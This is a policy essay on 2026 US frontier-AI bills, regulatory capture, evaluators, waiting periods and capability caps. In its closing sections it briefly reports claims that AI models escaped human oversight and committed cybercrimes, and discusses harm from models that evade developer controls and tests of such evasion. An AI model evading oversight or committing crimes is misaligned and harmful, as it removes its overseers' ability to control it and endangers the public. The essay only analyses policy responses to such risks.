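In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. The draft would have paired twice-yearly audits of leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from industry groups.

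The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, complained that a bipartisan draft preempting state AI laws for three years did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing as written.

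Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, went further and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, says the ads barely mentioned its safety provisions and linked pre-emption to civil rights violations and school shootings. He attributes the campaign partly to the alliance that had defeated the 2025 moratorium, which included unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models. He also thinks the safety groups expected better terms if they waited.

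Health groups had accepted a similar bargain in the 2009 tobacco law. The AI safety groups refused, and the terms improved seven weeks later, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which overrode fewer state laws. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, called it a step in the right direction.

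Trahan's office quoted about a dozen supporters of the bill, none from a company that develops frontier models. The companies may not have opposed it, but a group whose support was essential to a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition would usually be quoted or be known to be lobbying quietly. The clearest commercial gain would go to auditors, since the bill would require developers to hire outside verifiers. American testing laboratories already benefit from a similar requirement for electrical equipment.

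Waiting has also had a drawback. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By December, three serious frontier bills were before Congress. None would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call remarkable. Obernolte's name is not on the revised FRONTIER Act. The proposed terms are now better for the safety groups, but there is still no federal law.

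### Companies that ask to slow down

The companies' public position changed in the second half of 2026. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, which announced a bill in response.

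The day before, by contrast, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and others had formed an alliance to "build and share open tools" for AI security, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. Openly shared AI is harder to restrict once people have copied it, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use, has little to gain from slower development. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Anthropic all year over China and open-source AI.

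In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman, Musk, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded favorably.

The Trump administration did not support limits on frontier AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Trump said whoever wins AI wins. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making their products safe. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted the federal government to do much more.

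Sacks had a point that Anthropic could slow down if Amodei thought development was too fast. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers without making the industry much safer. In an invented example, two equal companies each earn $10 billion a year, and each can spend $4 billion to rush out its next model. If one rushes while the other waits, it takes $6 billion of the other's revenue.

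| | Other company waits | Other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company waits | keeps $10 billion | keeps $4 billion |
| This company rushes | keeps $12 billion | keeps $6 billion |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each keeps $6 billion. If they could agree to wait, each would keep $10 billion, and researchers would have more time to make the models safe. One would therefore expect both a frightened company and a greedy one to request a joint slowdown. Customers would get the new models later. A third company outside the agreement might take the market, so both kinds of company would also want the law to bind everyone.

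Bores and the state legislators behind the California and Illinois laws took up the idea of an agreement, asking the companies for an independently verified pact to pace development (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

Amodei followed up at the end of November by proposing federal legislation, including what *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes as a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Anthropic had already begun applying a 14-day version to itself. The same week, Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Brockman had by then backed both a call for limits and a political committee that had spent heavily to defeat Bores, a sponsor of limits. Either Brockman's views had changed, or he wanted a kind of limit that Bores's allies did not.

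The SAFE AI Act has much in common with Amodei's plan. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. Its sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, and Amodei also wants a federal floor. The resemblance alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the act, because the sponsors credited recent incidents and experts' warnings and published their outline before Amodei's second essay.

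There is better evidence that legislators borrowed one of Amodei's ideas. On the weekend of the September essay, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. Targeted News Service recorded the introduction of his MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill relies on independent organizations to verify companies' models. Schiff acted as the "political entrepreneur" that Simmons, Yonk and Thomas describe, taking a proposal from one group and a moral argument from another.

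### The bill both sides endorsed

One 2026 bill has the mix of supporters that Yandle would predict. Members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July. It would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, when they share information about security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if their only purpose is to reduce the risk and they give written notice first. The attorney general could go to court to stop abuses.

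*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists 14 endorsements, including both Google and two technology trade associations and the advocacy groups Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Google's statement welcomed "clear rules of the road" for sharing intelligence and working together on standards. Encode's said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. A senator from each party presented the bill mainly as protection against China, since it would help American companies stop foreign rivals from copying their models.

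The bootleggers-and-Baptists pattern only partly matches support for the bill. The bill lets companies agree to slow down but does not require them to, so a company that endorses it has not accepted a limit on its own conduct. Most supporters have no obvious financial stake, and some companies that would benefit did not endorse it. The permission still has commercial value, as the example of the two rushing companies suggests, because an agreement to delay products looks like an agreement to restrict supply, which courts usually punish.

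Zephyr Teachout, a law professor known for her work on corruption and monopoly, attacked this kind of exemption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that companies don't need it to share safety information and that it would let the largest of them form a cartel. She sees it as part of a pattern with pre-emption and a special AI regulator, all of which would free the companies from laws that already apply to them. She writes that such immunity is "potentially worth trillions of dollars".

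She also offers two less cynical explanations. Technology investors grew used to the broad immunity that American law has given internet platforms since the 1990s, and people trained in forecasting catastrophes often know little law. She would instead strengthen ordinary liability, whistleblower lawsuits and state enforcement, because a company that captured one federal regulator would still have to answer to many other enforcers. She adds that investors avoid companies likely to face enormous damages.

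Liability is weakest against the harm that safety groups fear most. A court can make a company pay for an accident it can afford, but nobody would collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company or destroy the court. This is a reason to make some rules in advance, but it doesn't justify pre-emption or an antitrust exemption, so Teachout's objection to those is the stronger part of her case.

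### Charges of capture, from the right and the left

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025. A year later he wrote that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he expected that threshold eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If Anthropic did write the bill, that would be the same kind of evidence as Philip Morris's drafting sessions, but Sacks's post is only an accusation.

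Amodei's November plan met the same response. Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), and Terry, writing in the conservative National Review, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

Writers on the left make a similar charge but want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no rules, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, makes the fullest case. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He describes the September essay as "a series of proposals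 that all benefit Anthropic".

Karpf's best example is outside evaluation, because Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Yandle noticed the same preference among factories that had already installed the equipment a rule would require. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If they earned a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers matched the salaries, the same people would be paying both groups. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

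Any company that takes precautions before its competitors can comply with a law requiring them at little extra expense, whether it took them out of conscience or self-interest. Karpf's observation shows that Anthropic would gain from such a law, but not why Anthropic took the precautions. His objection to the evaluators is a separate matter, because it depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

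Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to that of employees, and that it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto the reports. Anthropic could withdraw this promise, so Karpf wants the government to require such access, as it does for banks. Amodei also wants a legal requirement, so he and Karpf disagree less about the remedy than about who should design it.

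Altman said in his 2023 testimony that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. In 2025, Amodei responded to Sacks on the charge of harming smaller firms, saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer for now. The point about customers is weaker, because most of those start-ups build products on Anthropic's models, while a bootlegger would want to burden companies building competing models.

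In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's general answer to the complaint that companies want special laws is that AI is advancing quickly while political institutions move slowly. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This pace explains why a developer might want new rules quickly, but it doesn't justify letting developers write them.

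### Executives who make the moral argument themselves

Yandle's account of Sunday liquor bans depends on two groups with different motives. In AI, the people who warn of catastrophe often run the companies that might cause it. Yandle noticed that Altman's testimony made a moral case for regulation that might also be profitable. This could be what he and Smith call a covert coalition.

That label assumes that the concern is insincere, but some evidence suggests otherwise. The July letter came from employees, many of whom presumably own shares in the companies whose growth they wanted governments to be able to control. Anthropic opposed pre-emption, which a company that wanted only the advantages of regulation would have had little reason to do. The theory can't be proved wrong if every executive who voices a moral concern counts as a disguised bootlegger. What a company lobbies for and what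 it gives up are better evidence of its executives' motives than what they say.

Support for limits has been mixed even within one company. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, lobbied against binding rules in Europe, opposed California's two bills, and called for limits again in 2026.

### Money between the companies and the advocates

Some funders of AI safety groups have also owned stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy has paid for much of the work on AI safety, invested in the same round. Anthropic has given money to the Public First network. Karpf describes the field as a very small world in which evaluators, advocates and company researchers know one another.

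These ties justify the critics' scrutiny, but they don't show that donations changed any group's position. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter asking every AI company to pause training more powerful models for six months, which would have held back Anthropic too. Testing for influence the way Bertrand and colleagues did in their study of corporate grants would require the dates of grants to AI groups and the groups' positions before and after them. The advertisements against Trahan attacked pre-emption, which Anthropic also opposed. This is only weak evidence for the critics, because unions and consumer groups with no such donor attacked it too.

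The sums may soon be much larger. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when those companies go public, and to spend some of the money on politics. Only a few safety groups are ready to receive it, and he fears that they would all pursue the same strategy. Some of the donors want the best models kept inside the companies, some want frequent public releases, and others want the government to take the companies over. An employee who gives to a safety group while still holding shares will have a financial stake in the rules that the group asks for, whether those rules raise or lower the share price.

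## Would frontier rules survive a weaker case for them?

In late 2026 the case for limits on frontier AI was getting stronger. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI models had recently escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes, and asked for binding government standards. The problem of limits outlasting the reasons for them therefore lies in the future, and it may never arise. How bad it would be depends on which limits Congress adopts, because some would create businesses whose revenue depends on the rule, while others would mostly cost companies money.

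### What would count as a weaker case

Anthropic wrote a draft AI safety bill, which a spokesperson confirmed after Politico obtained a copy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent foreseeable, imminent harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

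By that standard, the case for frontier rules would be weaker if companies released much stronger models for, say, five years and none caused harm on that scale. It would also be weaker if researchers found training methods that made models behave well in situations unlike any in their training, and outside teams tried hard to make those models misbehave and failed.

People could still disagree about what years without a serious incident show, because they can mean that the danger was small or that the rule worked. Suppose a skeptic and a supporter both give even odds that advanced AI is dangerous. Both think that if it is, an industry without effective rules has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year. Congress passes a rule, and five years go by without a serious incident.

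The skeptic thinks the rule does nothing. If the danger were real, five quiet years would have had only a 33 percent chance, so the skeptic lowers the probability of danger from 50 percent to about 25. The supporter thinks the rule cut the yearly risk to 2 percent. Five quiet years were then 90 percent likely even if the danger was real, so the supporter lowers the probability only to about 47 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from different beliefs about whether the rule works, and the quiet years can't resolve that disagreement.

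Better evidence would come from cases the rule doesn't cover. If people can download models as strong as the regulated ones, strip out their safeguards and run them for years without a disaster, models of that strength were probably not very dangerous. That would be less informative about stronger models, which worry safety groups most. Scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere whether or not governments were complying with the ozone treaty, but nobody has an equally direct measure of how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe.

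### Disclosure and outside testing

The cheapest rules require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would back such duties with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Leading companies already publish such plans, so the duty costs them little and gives them little advantage. If the moral argument faded, few firms would bother to defend or attack a disclosure law. It would probably stay in force through neglect, like most of the state policies that Freitas-Groff traced. That would do little harm, and the incident reports would help in deciding whether to end more expensive rules.

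Outside testing is different because it creates firms that depend on it for revenue. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license "independent verification organizations" and require every very large developer to hire one for continuing assessment. Suppose five developers, each with revenue of $50 billion, pay $50 million a year for this. Repeal would save each developer 0.1% of its revenue but cost the verifiers the entire $250 million, so the verifiers would fight much harder to keep the rule than the developers would to repeal it. American laboratories that certify low-risk electrical equipment also depend on a testing rule, and they have kept it without help from safety advocates.

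Verifiers may have customers before Congress passes any legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Some evaluators, such as METR, are nonprofits whose staff took the work because they worry about AI. These evaluators would be both Baptists and bootleggers. Even someone who sincerely believes in testing may be slow to notice that the tests have stopped finding anything if they earn a living from it.

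### What a $50 million test costs

The burden of a fixed cost on small rivals depends on where a law sets its lower limit. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, but a testing law could copy its threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

| Company's annual revenue | $50 million test as a share of revenue | With a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | Pays |
| $5 billion | 1% | Pays |
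| Just over $500 million | 10% | Pays |
| $100 million | 50% | Exempt |

Without the $500 million revenue threshold, testing would take half the revenue of a company with $100 million, but only a tiny share of the largest companies' revenue. The threshold exempts the smaller company, so the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just grown past $500 million. A leading developer would gain from the law mainly if its most threatening rivals were about that size.

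The FRONTIER Act's limit is much higher. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the "very large" category starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, measured over the previous three years. A yearly cost of $50 million would therefore be at most about 3 percent of such a company's average yearly revenue. In a statement from Congressman Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

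Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt that thresholds spare them. They may be right if investors price in the duties that a growing company will eventually face. On these figures, though, outside testing would do little to protect the leaders from small competitors and would mainly enrich the testers.

### Thresholds that count computing

Several laws also define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objected that the frontier moves, so a threshold that captures today's strongest models will eventually cover smaller firms that can't afford to comply. Sacks made the same complaint about Anthropic's bill.

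A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can also miss the strongest models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods accounted for much of the improvement. Ball estimates that efficiency rises by around 400 percent a year. If that means the same result takes a quarter of the computing each year, a result that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁶ next year and 2.5 × 10²⁵ the year after.

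A threshold of this kind could even favor the leader. Suppose the leading company trains its best model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a less efficient rival needs 3 × 10²⁶ to match it. Only the rival's model is legally a frontier model, so the rival bears the costs. A law that covers every model from a company that has ever crossed the threshold would limit that advantage. Ball recommends something close to this, regulating firms instead of models.

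LawAI, a legal research group, defends thresholds by comparing them to speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is as arbitrary as one of 66, but drivers need a number. LawAI also says AI thresholds will need regular updating. PolicyRisk says the FRONTIER Act provides for a review at least every two years but lets the regulator only raise the thresholds. Raising the revenue threshold would sensibly exempt smaller firms, but raising the computing threshold would miss still more of the efficient models that Kaplan describes, and only Congress could lower that threshold again.

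### Licenses

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

An approval to sell an e-cigarette can last for years, which helps explain why Altria paid $2.75 billion for NJOY. An AI model is out of date much sooner. In the example of Tullock's trap, a permit that brought in an extra $10 million a year forever sold for $200 million. If the permit lasted only two years, a buyer who wanted the same 5 percent return would pay about $18.6 million, so few owners would have much to lose from repeal.

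An established company's lasting advantage would be knowing how to get models approved. A company with a hundred compliance staff and a history with the regulator can license model after model, while a newcomer has to learn the process. Delay also favors whoever is already selling. If the regulator took well over a year per product, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes, a rival's model might be obsolete by the time it was approved.

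If the leading developer wanted to keep competitors out, one would usually expect it to ask for a strict license, not to limit the regulator's power. Anthropic's draft bill instead asks for a narrow power to block models. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

The draft would also serve Anthropic's interests by overriding some state AI laws. The company's opposition to pre-emption had looked like good evidence of its sincerity. The draft weakens that evidence, although Amodei wrote six weeks later that federal law should be mainly a floor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar emphasis in OpenAI's published blueprint, which specifies pre-emption far more fully than testing methods,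 thresholds or the assessing bodies.

Pre-emption of state laws is worth money to developers whether or not AI is dangerous. The June draft could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress combined a weak safety duty with broad pre-emption, developers would have a strong reason to defend the whole law even after the safety argument had collapsed, because repeal would let states regulate them again.

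### A wait before one model builds the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

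Whether this hurts the leader most depends on how a law defines the models that must wait. In a hypothetical example, a leading company finishes a new model today, and a follower finishes an equally good one three months later. Each model doubles the speed of its owner's research. The table shows a year's progress, measured in months of unaided work.

| Rule | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Leader's advantage |
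|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Three-month wait for every company's new model | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Three-month wait only for models that set a new record | 21 | 21 | 0 |

A waiting period preserves the gap between the two companies if it binds both, but eliminates it if it binds only record-setting models, because the follower's model matches an existing one and is therefore exempt. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could mean either kind of wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so it disadvantages Anthropic most when Anthropic is ahead.

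Karpf's suspicion of a leader who asks for a slowdown is therefore only half right. The leader would lose some of its research advantage under one version of the rule, but under both versions it could keep selling its new model during the wait. If slower progress let companies under the rule replace their models every six months instead of every four, and each model cost $3 billion to train, each company would save $3 billion a year. Those savings would disappear if a developer outside the rule caught up.

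The delays are short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. It projects that a 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and six-week training delay (Parekh, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected a heavy cost.

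### Caps and agreements to slow down

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or use of models whose abilities had grown without matching gains in safety.

A fixed cap that everyone must obey hurts the leader, because followers catch up to the cap and then all of them sell much the same product and compete on price. The leader gains only if the law exempts models that already exceed the cap, which would make it the only legal supplier of the best AI. Cigarettes on sale in 2007 were similarly exempt from the test that later products had to pass. No published proposal is known to contain such an exemption, but it would be the clause to look for.

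Workers might have more at stake than any AI company. If a cap kept AI from doing accounting, legal work or programming better than people, everyone in those jobs would earn more because of it. They would have a strong reason to keep the cap even if researchers showed that stronger models were safe. They are also voters, like the farmers behind the ethanol mandate, and unions have already taken part in fights over AI law. Their fears about jobs could justify some policy, but it would be a different policy from one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

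The proposed antitrust exemption imposes no obligations on companies and lets them do something that is otherwise legally risky. Large developers would defend it under almost any conditions, and they could cite foreign competition if nobody believed in catastrophe any more. But the exemption covers an agreement to delay a model only if the agreement's sole purpose is to reduce risk. If the risk were gone, such agreements should no longer qualify, provided that the attorney general was willing to argue this in court.

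| Rule | Who would make money from it | Likely fate if moral support fell |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Almost nobody | Stays through neglect |
| Outside testing | Licensed verifiers | Stays, with verifiers defending it |
| Licensing | Firms with experience of the process | Stays if approval is quick for them |
| Waiting period | Covered developers, if rivals wait too | Goes once a major developer wants to break away |
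| Cap on capability | Owners of any exempt models; workers it protects | Developers attack it, and workers may save it |
| Antitrust exemption | Large developers | Stays |

### The argument that limits would stick

Public-choice writers expect technology laws to outlive their purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The resulting laws favor established firms, for much the same reasons Stigler gave. Revising a rule is then so slow and legally risky that agencies stop trying, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law on fraud, negligence and contracts.

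His history supports the argument about permanence less than it seems to. His examples of panic include novels, comic books and video games, all of which Americans can now buy with little legal restriction. The laws and industry codes that those fears produced mostly did not last. He also chose inventions that turned out to be fairly harmless, so his examples can't show how often early fears are right.

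*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives an economic reason to expect capture. Training a leading model costs a lot and running it costs little, so the market tends toward one or a few producers. A few large firms can also organize a lobby more easily than the many firms that Coate and Morris thought might let a rule lapse. Vipra and Korinek add that concentration might make companies safer by reducing the pressure to hurry. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote, but Anthropic has since overtaken it, so the market may be concentrated without any firm having a secure position to defend.

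Matthew Barnett applied the worry to proposals for an AI pause in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He argued that a pause without a fixed end could well become indefinite, that campaigning for a vaguely defined pause makes this more likely, and that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a short one. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. He now has a financial interest in the question, but that doesn't affect whether his earlier argument is sound.

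Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work did much to spread concern about superintelligence, considers how long it is worth delaying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something that advanced AI might cure. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly and then pause briefly just before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

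Bostrom's argument implies that a limit that lasted too long would harm people with diseases AI could cure. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, and a limit stayed in force for five years after the danger had passed, many people would die of diseases that AI would have cured. Most of them would not know that the limit had kept a cure from them, and they could not organize to repeal it.

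### Who would want the limits gone

The weakness in the entrenchment argument is that AI companies would lose more from a tight cap than they could gain. Anthropic has reportedly been preparing to tell investors that its products could eventually serve markets worth more than $30 trillion, a figure Karpf cites. A company can't grow into such a market if the law stops its models from improving. A Sunday ban cost a liquor store hardly any sales, but a cap would take away most of the future growth that an AI company's share price depends on.

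Other firms would help remove the cap. Followers want to overtake the leader, developers who publish their models want people to build on them, Nvidia sells chips to all of them, and Andreessen Horowitz has already built a political operation to fight AI rules. The leading developers have seldom agreed on any bill. In the Sunday sales and scrubber cases, the rule ended after one side of the coalition was offered something better.

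Even Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh reports that Anthropic's steps are experiments, not permanent commitments. A company that wanted to lock in limits for its own benefit would be unlikely to describe them that way.

The moral advocates might also change their minds. NRDC did so on ethanol, though slowly and after the mandate no longer depended on its support. Many AI safety advocates are researchers who would rather build safe AI than have none, and some hold shares or have friends in the companies. Advocacy groups could be slower to change than individuals, since their donors give out of fear.

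### What supporters of a pause reply

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the idea of an excessive slowdown hard to take seriously at present. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. If that rule stayed in force ten years too long, hardly anyone would notice.

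This is a good reply about the rules now on offer, but it doesn't address Barnett's worry about the kind of pause Häggström wants.

Lifland goes further in his reply. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international slowdown, and hold back dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. The pause could end in principle, but the group expects that reaching this confidence will take many years. It thinks the greater danger is ending the pause too soon, because a year's unnecessary delay would lose a year of benefits, while ending a year early might lose everything, with no way to reverse the mistake.

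Anyone who accepts that asymmetry should tolerate a rule that lasts somewhat too long, as a safety margin. But the asymmetry can justify any length of delay if the required confidence is high enough. An agency could not apply "high confidence" as a test, because two honest regulators could look at the same evidence and disagree for a decade. Bostrom would add that waiting also causes deaths, which are irreversible.

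The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) avoided the problem by asking for less. They wanted the government to help develop tools for pacing, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Once the tools exist, that option is easy to keep. But the tools also give companies and officials a ready way to restrict output, and whoever controls them would have to be trustworthy long after the people who asked for them had left.

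### What the older cases predict

If frontier rules benefit somebody financially, they will probably survive even if the case for them weakens. Verifiers would have a stake in keeping a testing law, as distillers do in keeping the ethanol mandate, and developers would have a reason to defend a law that gave them pre-emption of state rules or antitrust immunity. Developers might then press for looser enforcement rather than repeal, as tobacco and vaping companies did in 2026. A law with pre-emption would then prevent little harm while still stopping states from passing their own rules.

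If a rule only stops companies from building better models, the opposite mistake, repealing it too early, is more likely. A few quiet years would make voters less afraid, and companies would stand to make enormous sums from repeal. The limit could be lifted while the danger was still real, because the rule had kept those years quiet. DuPont had substitutes to sell when governments restricted CFCs. A developer under a cap would need something equally profitable that it could still sell, and nobody has said what that would be.

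A cap backed by an international agreement would be harder to undo, because each country would need some assurance that the others were not preparing to race ahead. A cap that protected many jobs would be harder still. Barnett's fear seems most reasonable under these conditions, but no bill now before Congress comes close to creating them.

This forecast would be wrong if testing firms did not oppose ending a useless testing law, or if leading developers spent money to keep a cap that was reducing their own sales.

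### Ways to let a rule end

Ethanol's tax credit expired under a sunset clause, while the ethanol mandate, which had no such clause, survived. Congress often fails to pass bills for reasons unrelated to their merits, so a sunset clause could let a sound AI rule lapse in the middle of a budget fight. Companies might also wait for the rule to expire. A long term with an early review would reduce both problems, though a vote every few years also gives legislators a chance to collect contributions from everyone concerned.

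The most prominent time limit in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its freeze on state laws after three years, Roll Call reported. That was sensible, because companies would have defended pre-emption longest. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts mentions no sunset clause in any of them, though the texts may still change.

Scheduled reviews are more common. SB 53 directs a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program to give Congress evidence for regulation. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. The options range from standards and licensing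 to nationalization, and a review limited to choosing a kind of oversight is unlikely to conclude that there should be less. The Montreal Protocol's reviews have worked well, but they have never had to address whether there should be less regulation either.

Which way an agency can change a limit matters as much as the timetable. Amodei proposes an agency that could lengthen the waiting period, but in that passage he doesn't say whether it could also shorten it. An agency that could do both would be better placed to follow the evidence.

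Exit criteria would specify in advance what evidence ends a limit. Amodei's fifth principle includes something similar, since it allows a model with matching safety gains to go ahead. Someone still has to judge whether the gains match, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure safety, but the cap has no natural end point. A workable criterion might be a cap that loosens by a set amount each time outside teams fail, under agreed conditions, to make the newest models evade control. People who disagree about the danger could agree on that test before they knew the result.

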